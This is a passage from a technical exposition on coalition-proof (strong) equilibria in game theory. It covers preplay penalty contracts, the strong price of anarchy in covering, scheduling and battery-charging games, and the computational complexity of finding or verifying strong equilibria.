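Measuring each deviation by the gain of the member who gains least would match strong equilibrium more closely. Liu and colleagues prove that minimising this quantity is NP-hard even approximately, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. This is true even for games with a small payoff table.

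The average is easier to handle. In a small game, a linear program finds the solution, with one variable for each joint choice and one constraint for each group deviation. Larger games have too many joint choices to list, so the algorithm simulates a repeated game between a "correlator", which picks joint choices, and a "deviator", which picks a group and its new actions. In each round, both pick what would have worked best against the other's past picks, with some random noise added. After $T$ rounds, the correlator's mix of joint choices is close to the minimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

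If we link every two players who both affect some player's payoff, the time a round takes grows exponentially with the treewidth of the resulting network, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. If the list of groups is short, for example because only pairs can deviate, the time does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

For general networks, the problem is NP-hard even if only single players can deviate. A distribution from which no single player gains by deviating is often easy to find, but the definition requires the smallest possible gain, which can be negative.

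### Changing the game before play

One option for someone who can change the rules is to make groups' plans easier to break. In Geffner and Tennenholtz's example, three pirates share 300 coins equally unless exactly two of them defect, in which case those two take 150 each. All three cooperating is a Nash equilibrium, but any two can gain by defecting together. The example then adds a third action, "betray". If one of the two betrays while the other defects, the betrayer gets all 300 coins, and if both betray, the third pirate gets everything. Two defectors can no longer trust each other, so cooperation becomes semi-strong.

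Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that adding actions can make any Nash equilibrium semi-strong if payoffs are bounded. If no player randomises in the equilibrium, one new action per player is enough. A player can use this action to report others who depart from the equilibrium. A correct report punishes them and gives the reporter more than any payoff in the original game, but a false report lowers the reporter's payoff.

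This protects bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the two-agent game with values 10, 6 and 0, a designer who protects $(B,B)$ makes it semi-strong. But $(A,A)$ then stops being an equilibrium, because each agent would gain by reporting the other for choosing $A$.

Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, instead makes cooperation a strong equilibrium. Before they play, the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives up some of their own payoff. The loss goes to nobody. In his two-player example, a contract that costs a defector 6 has this effect:

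| | **Before the contract** | **After the contract** |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 11, 1 | 5, 1 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 1, 11 | 1, 5 |
| **Both defect** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

Before the penalty, defecting raised a player's payoff by 1 if the other cooperated and by 5 if the other defected. The penalty of 6 exceeds both gains, so each player now prefers to cooperate whatever the other does, and neither incurs the penalty at the new equilibrium.

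In Fligler's $n$-player version, any two players face a prisoner's dilemma whatever the others do. This implies that a player always benefits when others cooperate more. Let $c$ be the joint choice in which everyone cooperates fully, and suppose a group moves from $c$ to $b$. If the penalty $r_i$ exceeds the most that player $i$ could ever gain by defecting, then for every member of the group,

$$u_i(b) - r_i < u_i(c_i, b_{-i}) \le u_i(c).$$

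The first inequality holds because $i$ would do better to cooperate, and the second because $i$ benefits if the other deviators cooperate too. Every member of the deviating group therefore loses, so side payments could not make the deviation worthwhile. The result also holds when outside restrictions rule out some players' most cooperative actions, if penalties rise at each step away from cooperation.

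The penalty may be too small if cooperation does not always help others. In another of Fligler's examples, three players get 8 each if they all cooperate. With a penalty of 2, cooperating is best for each player whatever the others do, but any two players who defect together get 9 each. Their plan to defect would not last without a binding agreement, because either of them could get 10 by cooperating instead. Cooperation is therefore semi-strong but not strong. A penalty above 3 would make it strong.

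Large enough penalties can make any joint choice in any finite game the only strong equilibrium, however bad it is. Enforcing them is difficult because someone outside the game must observe what each player does and collect or destroy what defectors give up, so that no player ends up with it. Fligler gives an example in which three players get 7, 7 and 11 if they all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if only player 1 defects. A penalty of 10 leaves player 1 with 6 after defecting alone, less than the 7 from cooperating. But if player 2 receives the penalty, player 2 has 15 and can offer to return 4 if player 1 defects. Players 1 and 2 then get 10 and 11, so both prefer this to cooperating.

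The contract should also take effect only if everyone signs. Signing then never leaves a player worse off, since the alternative is the original game. If the contract bound anyone who signed, even alone, each player in the two-player example would prefer that only the other sign, because they could then get 11 by defecting against a partner bound to cooperate.

Fligler's approach therefore relies on the binding commitments that Bernheim and colleagues rule out. If groups can make such commitments too, coalition-proofness is no longer a good guide to what will last. The two defectors who get 9 each could sign their own contract penalising either of them for returning to cooperation, and their plan would then hold.

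## How far equilibria fall short as larger groups coordinate

When agents share an objective $W$ but at most $k$ of them can choose their actions together, they may stop at a joint choice well below the best one. Ferguson and colleagues measure the loss with the $k$-strong price of anarchy, the welfare of the worst $k$-strong equilibrium divided by the highest attainable welfare:

$$\text{SPoA}_k = \frac{\min \{W(a) : a \text{ is a } k\text{-strong equilibrium}\}}{\max_a W(a)}.$$

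$W$ is never negative, so this ratio lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. It cannot fall as $k$ rises, because raising $k$ can remove equilibria but cannot add any, and it reaches 1 when all $n$ agents can coordinate. Papers about costs usually divide the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible cost, so their ratios are at least 1 and lower is better.

The earlier game where all-$B$ was worth only 0.01 showed that guarantees for $k$ below $n$ have to rely on some structure in the problem. *Quality Guarantees on K-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Pearce and Tambe, 2007) gave the first such guarantees for teams whose members interact locally. Pearce and Tambe call a solution "$k$-optimal" if no group of $k$ or fewer agents can improve it, which in a team is the same as a $k$-strong equilibrium. Their guarantees depend on which agents interact,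 but not on the sizes of the rewards.

### The smoothness bound

Ferguson and colleagues start from a condition on what happens when part of a team switches to another plan. Let $a$ and $b$ be any two joint choices. Choose a group $S$ of $k$ agents at random and let its members switch from their actions in $a$ to their actions in $b$. The problem is "smooth" for groups of size $k$, with numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$, if for every $a$ and $b$

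$$\text{average over } S \text{ of } W(b_S, a_{-S}) \ \ge\ \lambda W(b) - \mu W(a).$$

Now let $a$ be a $k$-strong equilibrium and $a^*$ the best joint choice. No group of $k$ agents can raise $W$ by switching to its part of $a^*$, so

$$W(a) \ge W(a^*_S, a_{-S}) \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ of size } k.$$

The left side is the same for every group, so it is also at least as large as the average of the right side:

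$$W(a) \ge \text{average over } S \text{ of } W(a^*_S, a_{-S}).$$

Smoothness with $b = a^*$ then gives

$$W(a) \ge \lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(a).$$

Adding $\mu W(a)$ to both sides and dividing by $(1+\mu)W(a^*)$ gives the bound:

$$\frac{W(a)}{W(a^*)} \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}.$$

The same argument gives a bound for every group size up to $k$, and the largest of these bounds applies. It usually comes from groups of exactly $k$. If one pair of numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ works for a whole class of problems, the guarantee holds even when the designer's model is wrong, as long as the true problem belongs to the class.

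### Labelling resources by who uses them

Finding good values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ could be as hard as solving the original problem. Ferguson and colleagues avoid this in resource allocation problems, where each agent chooses a set of resources or tasks. A resource $r$ with value $v_r$ and $j$ users contributes $v_r w(j)$ to welfare, where $w$ describes how the contribution depends on the number of users.

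To compare an equilibrium with the optimum, they label each resource with three counts:

- $e$, the agents who use it only at the equilibrium;
- $o$, the agents who use it only at the optimum;
- $x$, the agents who use it at both.

A resource then has $e + x$ users at the equilibrium and $o + x$ at the optimum. If a group switches to its optimal actions, and it includes $\alpha$ of the first kind of user and $\beta$ of the second, the resource has $e + x - \alpha + \beta$ users. The number of groups of size $z$ with this composition is

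$$\binom{e}{\alpha}\binom{o}{\beta}\binom{n-e-o}{z-\alpha-\beta}.$$

The labels therefore determine the average welfare after a random group of any size switches. Nothing else about the resources matters except the total value $\theta(e,x,o)$ of those with each label. The search for the worst problem becomes a linear program in these totals:

- maximise the optimum's welfare, $\sum \theta(e,x,o)\,w(o+x)$;
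- keep the equilibrium's welfare, $\sum \theta(e,x,o)\,w(e+x)$, equal to 1;
- for each group size from 1 to $k$, keep the average welfare after a switch at or below 1.

The $k$-strong price of anarchy for the whole class is 1 divided by the maximum. With 20 agents there are 1,770 possible labels, so a computer can solve the program easily.

The program requires only that groups of each size do not gain on average, whereas an equilibrium requires that no group gains. The answer is still exact because Ferguson and colleagues use a solution of the program to build a problem that repeats every resource for each possible ordering of the agents. In this problem, all groups of the same size are in the same position, so if they do not gain on average, none of them gains.

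### Covering tasks with three agents

In a covering problem, a task counts in full once at least one agent does it. Suppose three agents stand in a ring, and each has a main task worth 2. An agent can do either its own main task, or the next agent's main task plus an extra task worth $v$ that only it can do.

| **Agents who move** | **Main tasks done** | **W** |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3 | 6 |
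| **One** | 2 | 4 + v |
| **Two** | 2 | 4 + 2v |
| **Three** | 3 | 6 + 3v |

An agent that moves alone abandons its main task and duplicates the next agent's. When two move, one of them takes over the other's main task, so only one main task is left undone. Whether all three agents stay put depends on $v$ and on how many can coordinate:

| **Largest group** | **Highest v at which staying is an equilibrium** | **W if all stay** | **W if all move** | **Ratio** |
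|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 6 | 12 | 1/2 |
| **2** | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2/3 |
| **3** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

No covering problem with three agents has a lower ratio. To prove this, take any covering problem with $n$ agents, a $k$-strong equilibrium $a$ and the optimum $a^*$. Let $X$ be the total value of the tasks that agents do only at $a$, $Y$ the value of those they do at both $a$ and $a^*$, and $Z$ the value of those they do only at $a^*$. Then $W(a) = X + Y$ and $W(a^*) = Y + Z$.

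Let a random group of $k$ agents switch to its optimal actions. It picks up each task in $Z$ with probability at least $k/n$, and drops each task in $X$ with probability at most $k/n$. A task in $Y$ goes undone only if the group includes an agent who does it now and leaves out an agent who would do it at the optimum, which has probability at most $\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{n-k}{n-1}$. Since no group gains, the average gain cannot exceed the average loss. Cancelling $k/n$ gives

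$$Z \le X + \frac{n-k}{n-1}\,Y.$$

Adding $Y$ to both sides gives

$$W(a^*) \le X + \left(1 + \frac{n-k}{n-1}\right) Y \le \frac{2n-k-1}{n-1}\,W(a).$$

The worst equilibrium therefore reaches at least $(n-1)/(2n-k-1)$ of the optimum. This fraction is also the exact answer to the linear program for covering problems. For three agents, it equals 1/2, 2/3 and 1 when $k$ is 1, 2 and 3, as in the table.

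In a three-agent problem, the smoothness parameters are $\lambda = 2/3$ and $\mu = 0$ for pairs, and $\lambda = 1/3$ and $\mu = -1/3$ for single agents. Ferguson and colleagues define $\mu$ as non-negative, but the derivation works whenever $1 + \mu$ is positive. Without negative values of $\mu$, the smoothness guarantee for single agents would be at most 1/3 instead of 1/2.

### Covering tasks with 20 agents

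For 20 agents, Ferguson and colleagues published a curve that rises from 1/2 when agents move alone to 1 when all can coordinate. The formula gives the values in between:

| **Largest group** | **Guaranteed share of the optimum** |
|---|---|
| **1** | 50% |
| **2** | 51% |
| **5** | 56% |
| **10** | 66% |
| **15** | 79% |
| **19** | 95% |
| **20** | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes at larger group sizes. The guarantee passes 75% only when groups of 14 can coordinate, which is discouraging for a designer who can connect agents only in pairs or small teams.

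A problem with only 400 tasks can attain these values. For every ordered pair of agents, there is a task worth 1 that the first agent does now and the second would do at the optimum. Each agent also has a task worth $20 - k$ that it would do only at the optimum. If $z$ agents switch, they leave tasks worth $z(20 - z)$ undone and pick up new tasks worth $z(20 - k)$, so no group of up to $k$ agents gains. In real problems, agents' tasks are unlikely to overlap this evenly, and small groups may achieve much more than the table guarantees.

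### What larger groups cost

Ferguson and colleagues first study a round-robin procedure, in which every group of $k$ agents takes a turn in a fixed order and chooses the joint action with the highest $W$. The procedure stops after a full round without a change, at a $k$-strong equilibrium. If each agent has $m$ actions, the number of times the agents have to calculate $W$ is at most of order

$$m^n \left(\frac{m}{m-1}\right)^k.$$

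A round takes longer with larger groups, but it also rules out more joint choices. With ten actions per agent, these effects nearly cancel, and raising $k$ from 1 to 5 increases the bound by only about 52%, but with two actions it multiplies the bound by 16. The bigger problem is the factor $m^n$, the total number of joint choices, which is $10^{25}$ for 25 agents with ten actions each.

These are worst cases, and the agents may reach a good solution long before they stop. If random groups take turns instead, they still reach a $k$-strong equilibrium with probability 1, and smoothness limits how bad outcomes can be before then. In a covering problem with three agents, where $\mu = 0$ for pairs, a single update by a random pair brings expected welfare to at least 2/3 of the optimum from any starting point. Ferguson and colleagues prove more generally that when $\mu$ is not negative, average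 expected welfare over $T$ updates is at least $(T-1)/(2T)$ times the smoothness guarantee, or about half of it after many updates.

They also simulated random groups on randomly generated problems with 25 agents and 100 resources. Each resource had a value between 0 and 1. Each agent had between one and ten actions, and each action included each resource with probability 0.25. A resource with $j$ users contributed its value times $je^{-j/5}$, which rises until five agents use it and then falls because of crowding. In each of 100 runs, the agents started from a random joint choice, and only groups of exactly $k$ agents updated, for $k$ from 1 to 5.

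Larger groups achieved higher welfare, both after the same number of updates and in the long run. But each update took much more computation. An agent had 5.5 actions on average, so a random group of five had about 5,000 joint actions to compare. Small groups reached moderate welfare with fewer welfare calculations, but large groups reached high welfare much more often. A sensible approach would be to let agents improve alone first and form larger groups only once they are stuck.

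The simulation compares welfare across group sizes but does not compare it with the optimum, so it does not show how far welfare fell below the optimum with groups of five. Checking that a state withstands deviations by every group of five would also take a lot of work, since 25 agents can form 53,130 such groups.

### Giving agents a different objective

Agents who maximise $W$ may end up at a worse equilibrium than agents who maximise something else. In a covering problem, an agent gains nothing by duplicating another's task, even if doing so would free the other agent for a more useful one. A designer can encourage such moves with a different shared objective $U$ that gives some credit for a second agent on a task, while still judging the result by $W$.

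In the ring example with two agents, each can stay with its main task worth 2, or take the other's main task and an extra task worth $v$. If both maximise $W$, staying is a Nash equilibrium for $v$ up to 2. At $v = 2$, staying yields 4 and moving together would yield 8. If both instead maximise $U$, and $U$ counts a second agent on a task as worth half as much as the first, one agent moving alone changes $U$ from 4 to $3 + v$. Staying is then an equilibrium only for $v$ up to 1, where moving together would yield 6, so the worst ratio for staying is 4/6 instead of 4/8.

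Too much credit for duplication creates a different kind of bad equilibrium. Suppose one agent can only do a task worth 2, and the other can either help with it or do a separate task worth 1. With half credit, $U$ is 3 whichever the second agent chooses, so helping is an equilibrium, even though $W$ is then 2 instead of 3. More credit would make cases like this worse and less would make the ring worse, so half credit is the best compromise for two agents who move alone. It guarantees 2/3 of the optimum in every two-agent covering problem.

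Ferguson and colleagues report that, for 20 agents who move alone, the best such objective raises the guarantee from 50% to about 63%. Agents who maximise $W$ would need to coordinate in groups of nine to get the same guarantee.

An objective that suits lone agents can be harmful once they coordinate, so the designer has to know roughly how large the groups will be. If two agents can each choose between a task worth 3 and a task worth 1, then with half credit, $U$ is 4.5 when both choose the larger task and 4 when they split up. A pair that maximises $U$ therefore chooses the larger task together and achieves a $W$ of 3, when splitting up would have achieved 4.

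Ferguson and colleagues study this design problem for objectives that depend only on how many agents use each resource. They use one linear program to construct an objective and a performance guarantee for it. They use another to calculate an upper limit on what any such objective could guarantee, by allowing groups of different sizes to maximise different objectives. The guarantee equals the upper limit when agents move alone and when everyone can coordinate. For group sizes in between, there may be a gap, but it is often small, and the constructed objective often guarantees much more than $W$ does.

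A designer who already knew the optimum could make it the only equilibrium by using an objective that counts how many agents choose their action in that optimum. But the designer would have to solve the whole problem in advance, and again whenever something changed.

### Potential games with separate payoffs

All of these agents share one objective, so a $k$-strong equilibrium always exists. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2018), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, study players with separate payoffs and measure welfare by the sum of payoffs, $V(a) = \sum_i u_i(a)$. Suppose no payoff is ever negative and the game has a potential $P$ that stays close to welfare, so that for every joint choice

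$$\lambda V(a) \le P(a) \le \mu V(a).$$

They prove that every strong equilibrium then has at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the highest possible welfare.

The proof lets ever smaller groups consider the optimum $a^*$. Let $a$ be a strong equilibrium. If all players switched to $a^*$, at least one would not gain. Call this player 1. If everyone except player 1 switched, at least one of them would not gain either. Call this player 2, and continue until every player has a number. Let $c^i$ be the joint choice in which players $i$ to $n$ have switched and the others have not, so that $c^1 = a^*$ and $c^{n+1} = a$. By construction,

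$$u_i(a) \ge u_i(c^i) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The only difference between $c^{i+1}$ and $c^i$ is that player $i$ has also switched, so player $i$'s payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential. Since payoffs are not negative,

$$u_i(c^i) = u_i(c^{i+1}) + P(c^i) - P(c^{i+1}) \ge P(c^i) - P(c^{i+1}).$$

Adding these inequalities over all players cancels every potential except the first and the last:

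$$V(a) \ge P(a^*) - P(a) \ge \lambda V(a^*) - \mu V(a).$$

Rearranging gives the bound.

In one application, players divide their effort among friendships or joint projects, and the two players in each split its value equally. The potential is half of total welfare, so $\lambda = \mu = 1/2$ and every strong equilibrium has at least 1/3 of the maximum welfare. If more effort never reduces a project's value, the guarantee rises to 1/2. Nash equilibria have no such guarantee. For example, suppose there are four players A, B, C and D. Projects A–B and C–D are each worth 1 regardless of effort, while project B–C is worth a million if both B and C put all their effort into it and 0 otherwise. At a Nash equilibrium, B and C can stay in their small projects because neither gains by switching alone.

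The bound can be much weaker than one from a direct argument. In the max $k$-cut game, the potential is also half of total welfare, so the theorem guarantees 1/3. But as Gogoi notes, a player at a Nash equilibrium shares a colour with at most $1/k$ of its neighbours. With three colours, every Nash equilibrium therefore separates at least two thirds of all neighbouring pairs, whether or not it withstands group deviations.

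Bachrach and colleagues have a similar result for games without a potential. Suppose a player who joins the game never lowers welfare, and each player receives at least a fraction $\gamma$ of what it adds to welfare. Then every strong equilibrium has at least $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the best welfare. In the earlier example of two robots and a crate, each robot adds 8 at site B. If they split the value of each site equally, each gets 4 at site B, so $\gamma = 1/2$ and the guarantee is 1/3. They do better than the guarantee, because both working at site A is then a strong equilibrium with the optimal value of 10.

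### Bounds without an equilibrium

A bound on the worst strong equilibrium is uninformative if the game has no strong equilibrium, because any statement about all members of an empty set is true. Andelman and colleagues therefore define the strong price of anarchy only for games that have one.

In the network creation game, whether a strong equilibrium exists can depend on the price of a link, $\alpha$. Each player pays $\alpha$ for every link it builds, plus the sum of its distances to all the other players. If $\alpha$ is at least 2, a strong equilibrium exists, and none costs more than twice the optimum. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2 and there are at least five players, there is no strong equilibrium. In that range, for example, a network is not a strong equilibrium if three of its players have no links among them, because each of the three can build one link to form a triangle. Each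 then pays less than 2 for its link and shortens its distances by at least 2 in total.

For games without a strong equilibrium, Bachrach and colleagues study groups that keep changing their actions forever. At each step, a randomly selected group, with smaller groups more likely, chooses the joint action that maximises its members' total payoff. In the long run, average welfare is at least the earlier guarantee divided by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. For the friendship game with 20 players, this lowers the guarantee from 33% to about 9% of the optimum.

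The actual outcome can be much better. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the rule picks a single player two thirds of the time, and that player always defects. Otherwise it picks the pair, who always cooperate. In the long run, both players cooperate a third of the time, only one defects a third of the time, and both defect a third of the time. Their average total payoff is 0.87, or 72% of the maximum, compared with 33% at the only Nash equilibrium.

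This result assumes that group members can compensate one another. When the pair returns to cooperation from a state with one defector, the defector's payoff falls from 1 to 0.6, so it would refuse without a side payment.

### Job scheduling

In job scheduling, each job chooses one of $m$ machines, and its cost is the total load on that machine. A $k$-strong equilibrium exists for every $k$, so the bounds always apply to at least one equilibrium. Andelman and colleagues define the social cost as the highest load on any machine, and let a job's size depend on the machine that runs it.

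Suppose there are $m$ jobs and $m$ machines, and each job takes 0.001 hours on its own best machine and an hour on any other. If every job runs on the next job's best machine, all of them take an hour. A job that moves alone to its best machine does not gain, because it shares that machine with a job that needs an hour there. Even $m - 1$ jobs cannot all gain by moving together, because at least one would find its best machine still occupied by the job that stays. The jobs therefore take 1,000 times as long as they would at the optimum, and smaller best times would make this ratio arbitrarily large. But if all $m$ jobs can coordinate, they all move to their best machines.

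With no limit on group size, a strong equilibrium costs at most $2m - 1$ times the optimum, and in some problems it costs $m$ times as much. A three-machine example of the latter has these sizes:

| | **Machine 1** | **Machine 2** | **Machine 3** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job 1** | 1 | – | 1 |
| **Job 2** | 1 | 2 | – |
| **Job 3** | – | 1 | 3 |

A dash means that the job cannot use the machine. If each job uses the machine with its own number, the highest load is 3. Job 1 already has its lowest possible cost, so it will not join a group. Job 2 would then have to share machine 1 at a cost of 2, which is no improvement, so it stays where it is. Job 3 would have to share machine 2 at a cost of 3, which is no improvement either. But if job 1 moved to machine 3 without gaining anything itself, the others could also move and every job would have a cost of 1. The weak convention allows this group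 move, so it rules out the poor equilibrium.

When there are many jobs, an equilibrium that withstands only small groups can be far from optimal. Even with two machines, an equilibrium that withstands every group of up to $k$ of the $n$ jobs can be $n/(2k)$ times as bad as the optimum, or 50 times as bad with 1,000 jobs and groups of up to ten. When $k$ is at least the number of machines $m$, Andelman and colleagues also prove an upper bound of $2nm/\lfloor k/m \rfloor + 4m$, which falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

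On identical machines, by contrast, the worst strong equilibrium is about as bad as the worst Nash equilibrium. When there are many machines, both can have a makespan nearly twice the optimum.

### Household batteries

Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games*, found an even sharper threshold. In their model, automated agents manage household batteries over $T$ time steps, buying surplus energy and selling it later, at prices everyone knows in advance. Welfare is the amount of surplus energy that reaches someone who needs it. An agent pays a prohibitive penalty for a trade the grid does not need.

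Even when groups of up to $T - 2$ agents can coordinate, the worst equilibrium can deliver no energy, whatever the prices. In the example that proves this for four time steps, a surplus in the first step has to reach a customer in the fourth through three batteries. The power lines between the households are open at different times, so each battery has to hold the energy for one step and then pass it on. No two of the three agents can complete the chain, so doing nothing remains an equilibrium when pairs can coordinate, even though all three together could deliver the energy.

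If prices rise over time and groups of $T - 1$ agents can coordinate, any equilibrium that withstands such groups achieves at least $1/T$ of the optimum. With $T = 24$ hourly steps, an equilibrium that withstands groups of 23 is guaranteed about 4% of the optimum, but one that withstands only groups of 22 has no guarantee. Krogmann and colleagues also show that a Nash equilibrium may not exist when there are more than two steps, so there may be no equilibrium for this guarantee to apply to either.

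Coordination cannot bring equilibria much closer to the best outcome. Suppose a single battery could store one unit of surplus in every odd hour and deliver it in the next, delivering 12 units a day. If the price rises every hour, its owner earns most by buying one unit in the first hour and selling it in the last, so only one unit reaches a customer. There is no other agent to coordinate with, so the loss comes entirely from the difference between the owner's profit and the shared goal.

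## Finding group-proof states by computation and by learning

Guarantees about strong equilibria help a designer only if someone can find one or the agents can reach one themselves. How hard it is to find one depends partly on whether a computer can store the whole payoff table.

If the payoff table can be written out in full and players do not randomise, the search is simple. To test a joint choice $a$, the computer compares it with every other joint choice $b$. The players whose actions differ between $a$ and $b$ would have to move together, and $a$ fails if they would all gain. Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 joint choices, so testing all of them takes about a million comparisons. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm note in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium* (2013) that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

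But thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion joint choices. Large problems are therefore usually described more compactly, such as by a network with a cost function for each road, and the results for these descriptions are much less favourable.

### Maximum cut

Suppose each of $n$ agents is a vertex in a weighted graph and chooses one of two sides. Every agent receives $W$, the total weight of all edges between the two sides, whereas each player in the max $k$-cut game received only the weight of its own edges to neighbours on other sides.

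The strong equilibria are the joint choices that maximise $W$, which are the maximum cuts of the graph. Finding one therefore means solving the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no method can do it in polynomial time for every graph unless P = NP. *Generalised 2-Circulant Inequalities for the Max-Cut Problem* reports that the best exact methods of its time could handle only about 120 points. The difficulty comes entirely from the optimisation, because the agents have no conflict of interest.

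A Nash equilibrium can be much easier to find than a group-proof state. If all weights are 1, each profitable solo move raises $W$ by at least 1, so such moves reach an equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are neighbouring pairs. With 120 agents, that is at most 7,140 steps.

The agents may then stop too early. Suppose four agents form a square, with 1 and 2 on one side and 3 and 4 on the other. $W$ is 2, and no agent can raise it alone because each has one neighbour on its own side and one on the opposite side. If agents 2 and 3 swap sides, all four neighbouring pairs are separated and $W$ rises to 4.

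When the weights can be large numbers, even a Nash equilibrium may be hard to find, because a sequence of improvements can be exponentially long. The problem is then PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any search for a local optimum in which a computer can quickly check for an improving step. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for PLS-complete problems. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PLS-complete in general congestion games, and therefore in potential games that have a short description. But Hoefer and Skopalik report that a Nash equilibrium is easy to compute when costs rise with use and all travellers have the same origin and destination.

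### Checking a chain of roads

A strong equilibrium can be hard to recognise even when the only Nash equilibrium is obvious. Hoefer and Skopalik prove this with a longer version of the seaside network, in which two players choose between two parallel roads at every stage. The following costs fit their construction:

| **Stage** | **Main road, one driver** | **Main road, both drivers** | **Side road** |
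|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| **2** | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| **3** | 27.5 | 30 | 31.5 |

The main road has the lower cost at every stage whatever the other driver does, so both drivers take it throughout and each has a total cost of 90. If one driver instead takes the side road at stages 1 and 3, and the other takes it at stage 2, the first driver's cost is $33 + 25 + 31.5 = 89.5$ and the second's is $27 + 35 + 27.5 = 89.5$. Both costs are below 90, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

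The deal works because the drivers can use the first two stages to compensate whoever takes the side road at stage 3. That driver gives up 3 at stage 1 and saves 5 at stage 2, a net benefit of 2, which exceeds the extra 1.5. If the stage 3 costs were 28.5 for a lone driver on the main road and 30.5 on the side road, the compensation would have to be more than 0.5 and less than 1.5. Combining 3 and 5 can only give 0, 2, 3, 5 or 8, so no deal would be possible and the Nash equilibrium would be strong.

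With many stages, the drivers must determine whether some combination of additions and subtractions produces a target number, which is an NP-complete problem. It is therefore co-NP-hard to decide whether a given state is a strong equilibrium, or whether the game has one. A profitable deviation is easy to verify once found, but there may be no quick way to show that none exists.

The two-driver result depends on large numbers, but Hoefer and Skopalik prove that with many drivers the problem is hard even when the numbers are small. Limiting group size does not help in general either, because recognising a $k$-strong equilibrium is already hard with two drivers for any $k \ge 2$.

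Strong equilibria are easier to find when each player uses only one facility and crowding never helps. Hoefer and Skopalik can then find one in polynomial time, even if players value facilities differently. They first find a Nash equilibrium, then reassign players among its places to minimize total cost, moving only those who gain. From any starting point, a short series of solo moves followed by at most one group move reaches a strong equilibrium. With 20 players and 10 facilities, this takes at most 2,101 moves.

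### Bottleneck games

Bottleneck games, where players care only about their worst facility, always have a strong equilibrium if extra users never lower a facility's cost. Harks, Hoefer and colleagues (2012), in *Computing pure Nash and strong equilibria in bottleneck congestion games*, find one by starting with room for every player at every facility and then reducing the limits:

1. Take the facility that would be the most expensive if it were full, and lower its limit by one.
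2. Check whether all the players still fit.
3. If they do, continue. If they do not, restore the limit and fix the choices of the players who use that facility.

Take the earlier example of three jobs on two identical machines, where each job's cost is the number of jobs on its machine. Both limits start at 3. The method can lower one limit to 1 and the other to 2. If it then lowers the second limit to 1, only two jobs fit, so it restores that limit to 2 and fixes two jobs on that machine. The remaining job goes on the other machine, and the result is a strong equilibrium.

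The players whose choices the method fixes first have the highest costs. They cannot all gain by joining a deviation, because then the players would have fitted within the limits that the method had just found too tight. Given that these players stay put, the same argument applies to the rest.

With $n$ players and $m$ facilities, the method needs at most $nm$ checks. Each check is quick if all players travel from the same origin to the same destination. But if two players have different origins and destinations, finding a strong equilibrium is NP-hard. Suppose every road is free for one user and costs 1 for two. At a strong equilibrium, both players travel for free exactly when the network has routes for them that share no road. When roads are one-way, deciding whether such routes exist is known to be NP-hard.

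Harks and colleagues also prove that recognising a strong equilibrium is co-NP-hard even in games where their method finds one quickly, and that this remains true when the group that might deviate is fixed in advance. Their method guarantees a strong equilibrium, but if the agents reach some other state by themselves, a designer may have no practical way to tell whether it is strong. Repeated group improvements would eventually lead to a strong equilibrium, since these games have a strong potential, but finding even one such improvement can be NP-hard.

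The method also avoids some poor strong equilibria. De Keijzer, Schäfer and Telelis give an example in *The Strong Price of Anarchy of Linear Bottleneck Congestion Games* where player 1 can use facility $x$ or $y$, and player 2 can use $y$ or $z$. Let $x$ cost 1, let $y$ cost 1 for a lone user and 1,000 each for two users, and let $z$ cost 1,000. If player 1 uses $y$ and player 2 uses $z$, the state is a strong equilibrium because player 1 gains nothing by moving to $x$. The method reduces the limits on the high-cost options first, so it puts player 1 on $x$ and player 2 on $y$, and each has a cost of 1.

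### When players can randomise

If groups can also deviate by randomising, comparing the cells of a payoff table is no longer enough. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017), in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*, give an example whose equilibria match those of this game:

| | **Heads** | **Tails** | **Pass** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
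| **Pass** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both passing is a Nash equilibrium, and no other cell gives both players more than 1. But if each player chooses between heads and tails by tossing a coin, each has an expected payoff of 2.5. This is also an equilibrium, and it withstands a joint deviation because the two payoffs never add up to more than 5.

To check a state, Gatti and colleagues imagine an extra player who always picks the group member with the smallest gain from a deviation. The group tries to make that smallest gain as large as possible. If the group can make it positive, every member gains and the state is not strong. For a fixed number of players, the check takes polynomial time, but the bound grows quickly with the number of players. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, it includes the factor $m^{n^2+n}$, which is $m^6$ for two players and $m^{30}$ for five.

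Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete for a fixed number of players, but only because of strong equilibria in which players randomise. Gatti and colleagues explained in 2013 why these are rare. In a two-player game, all the payoff pairs for the actions in use must lie on one line, as (5, 0) and (0, 5) do above. Otherwise the players could move to a mixture that both prefer. A tiny random change to the payoffs almost always breaks this alignment, leaving only strong equilibria without randomising, which a computer can find from the table.

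They also construct games based on the rare cases. With 40 actions per player, a method that tries possible sets of actions one by one may need about a trillion attempts.

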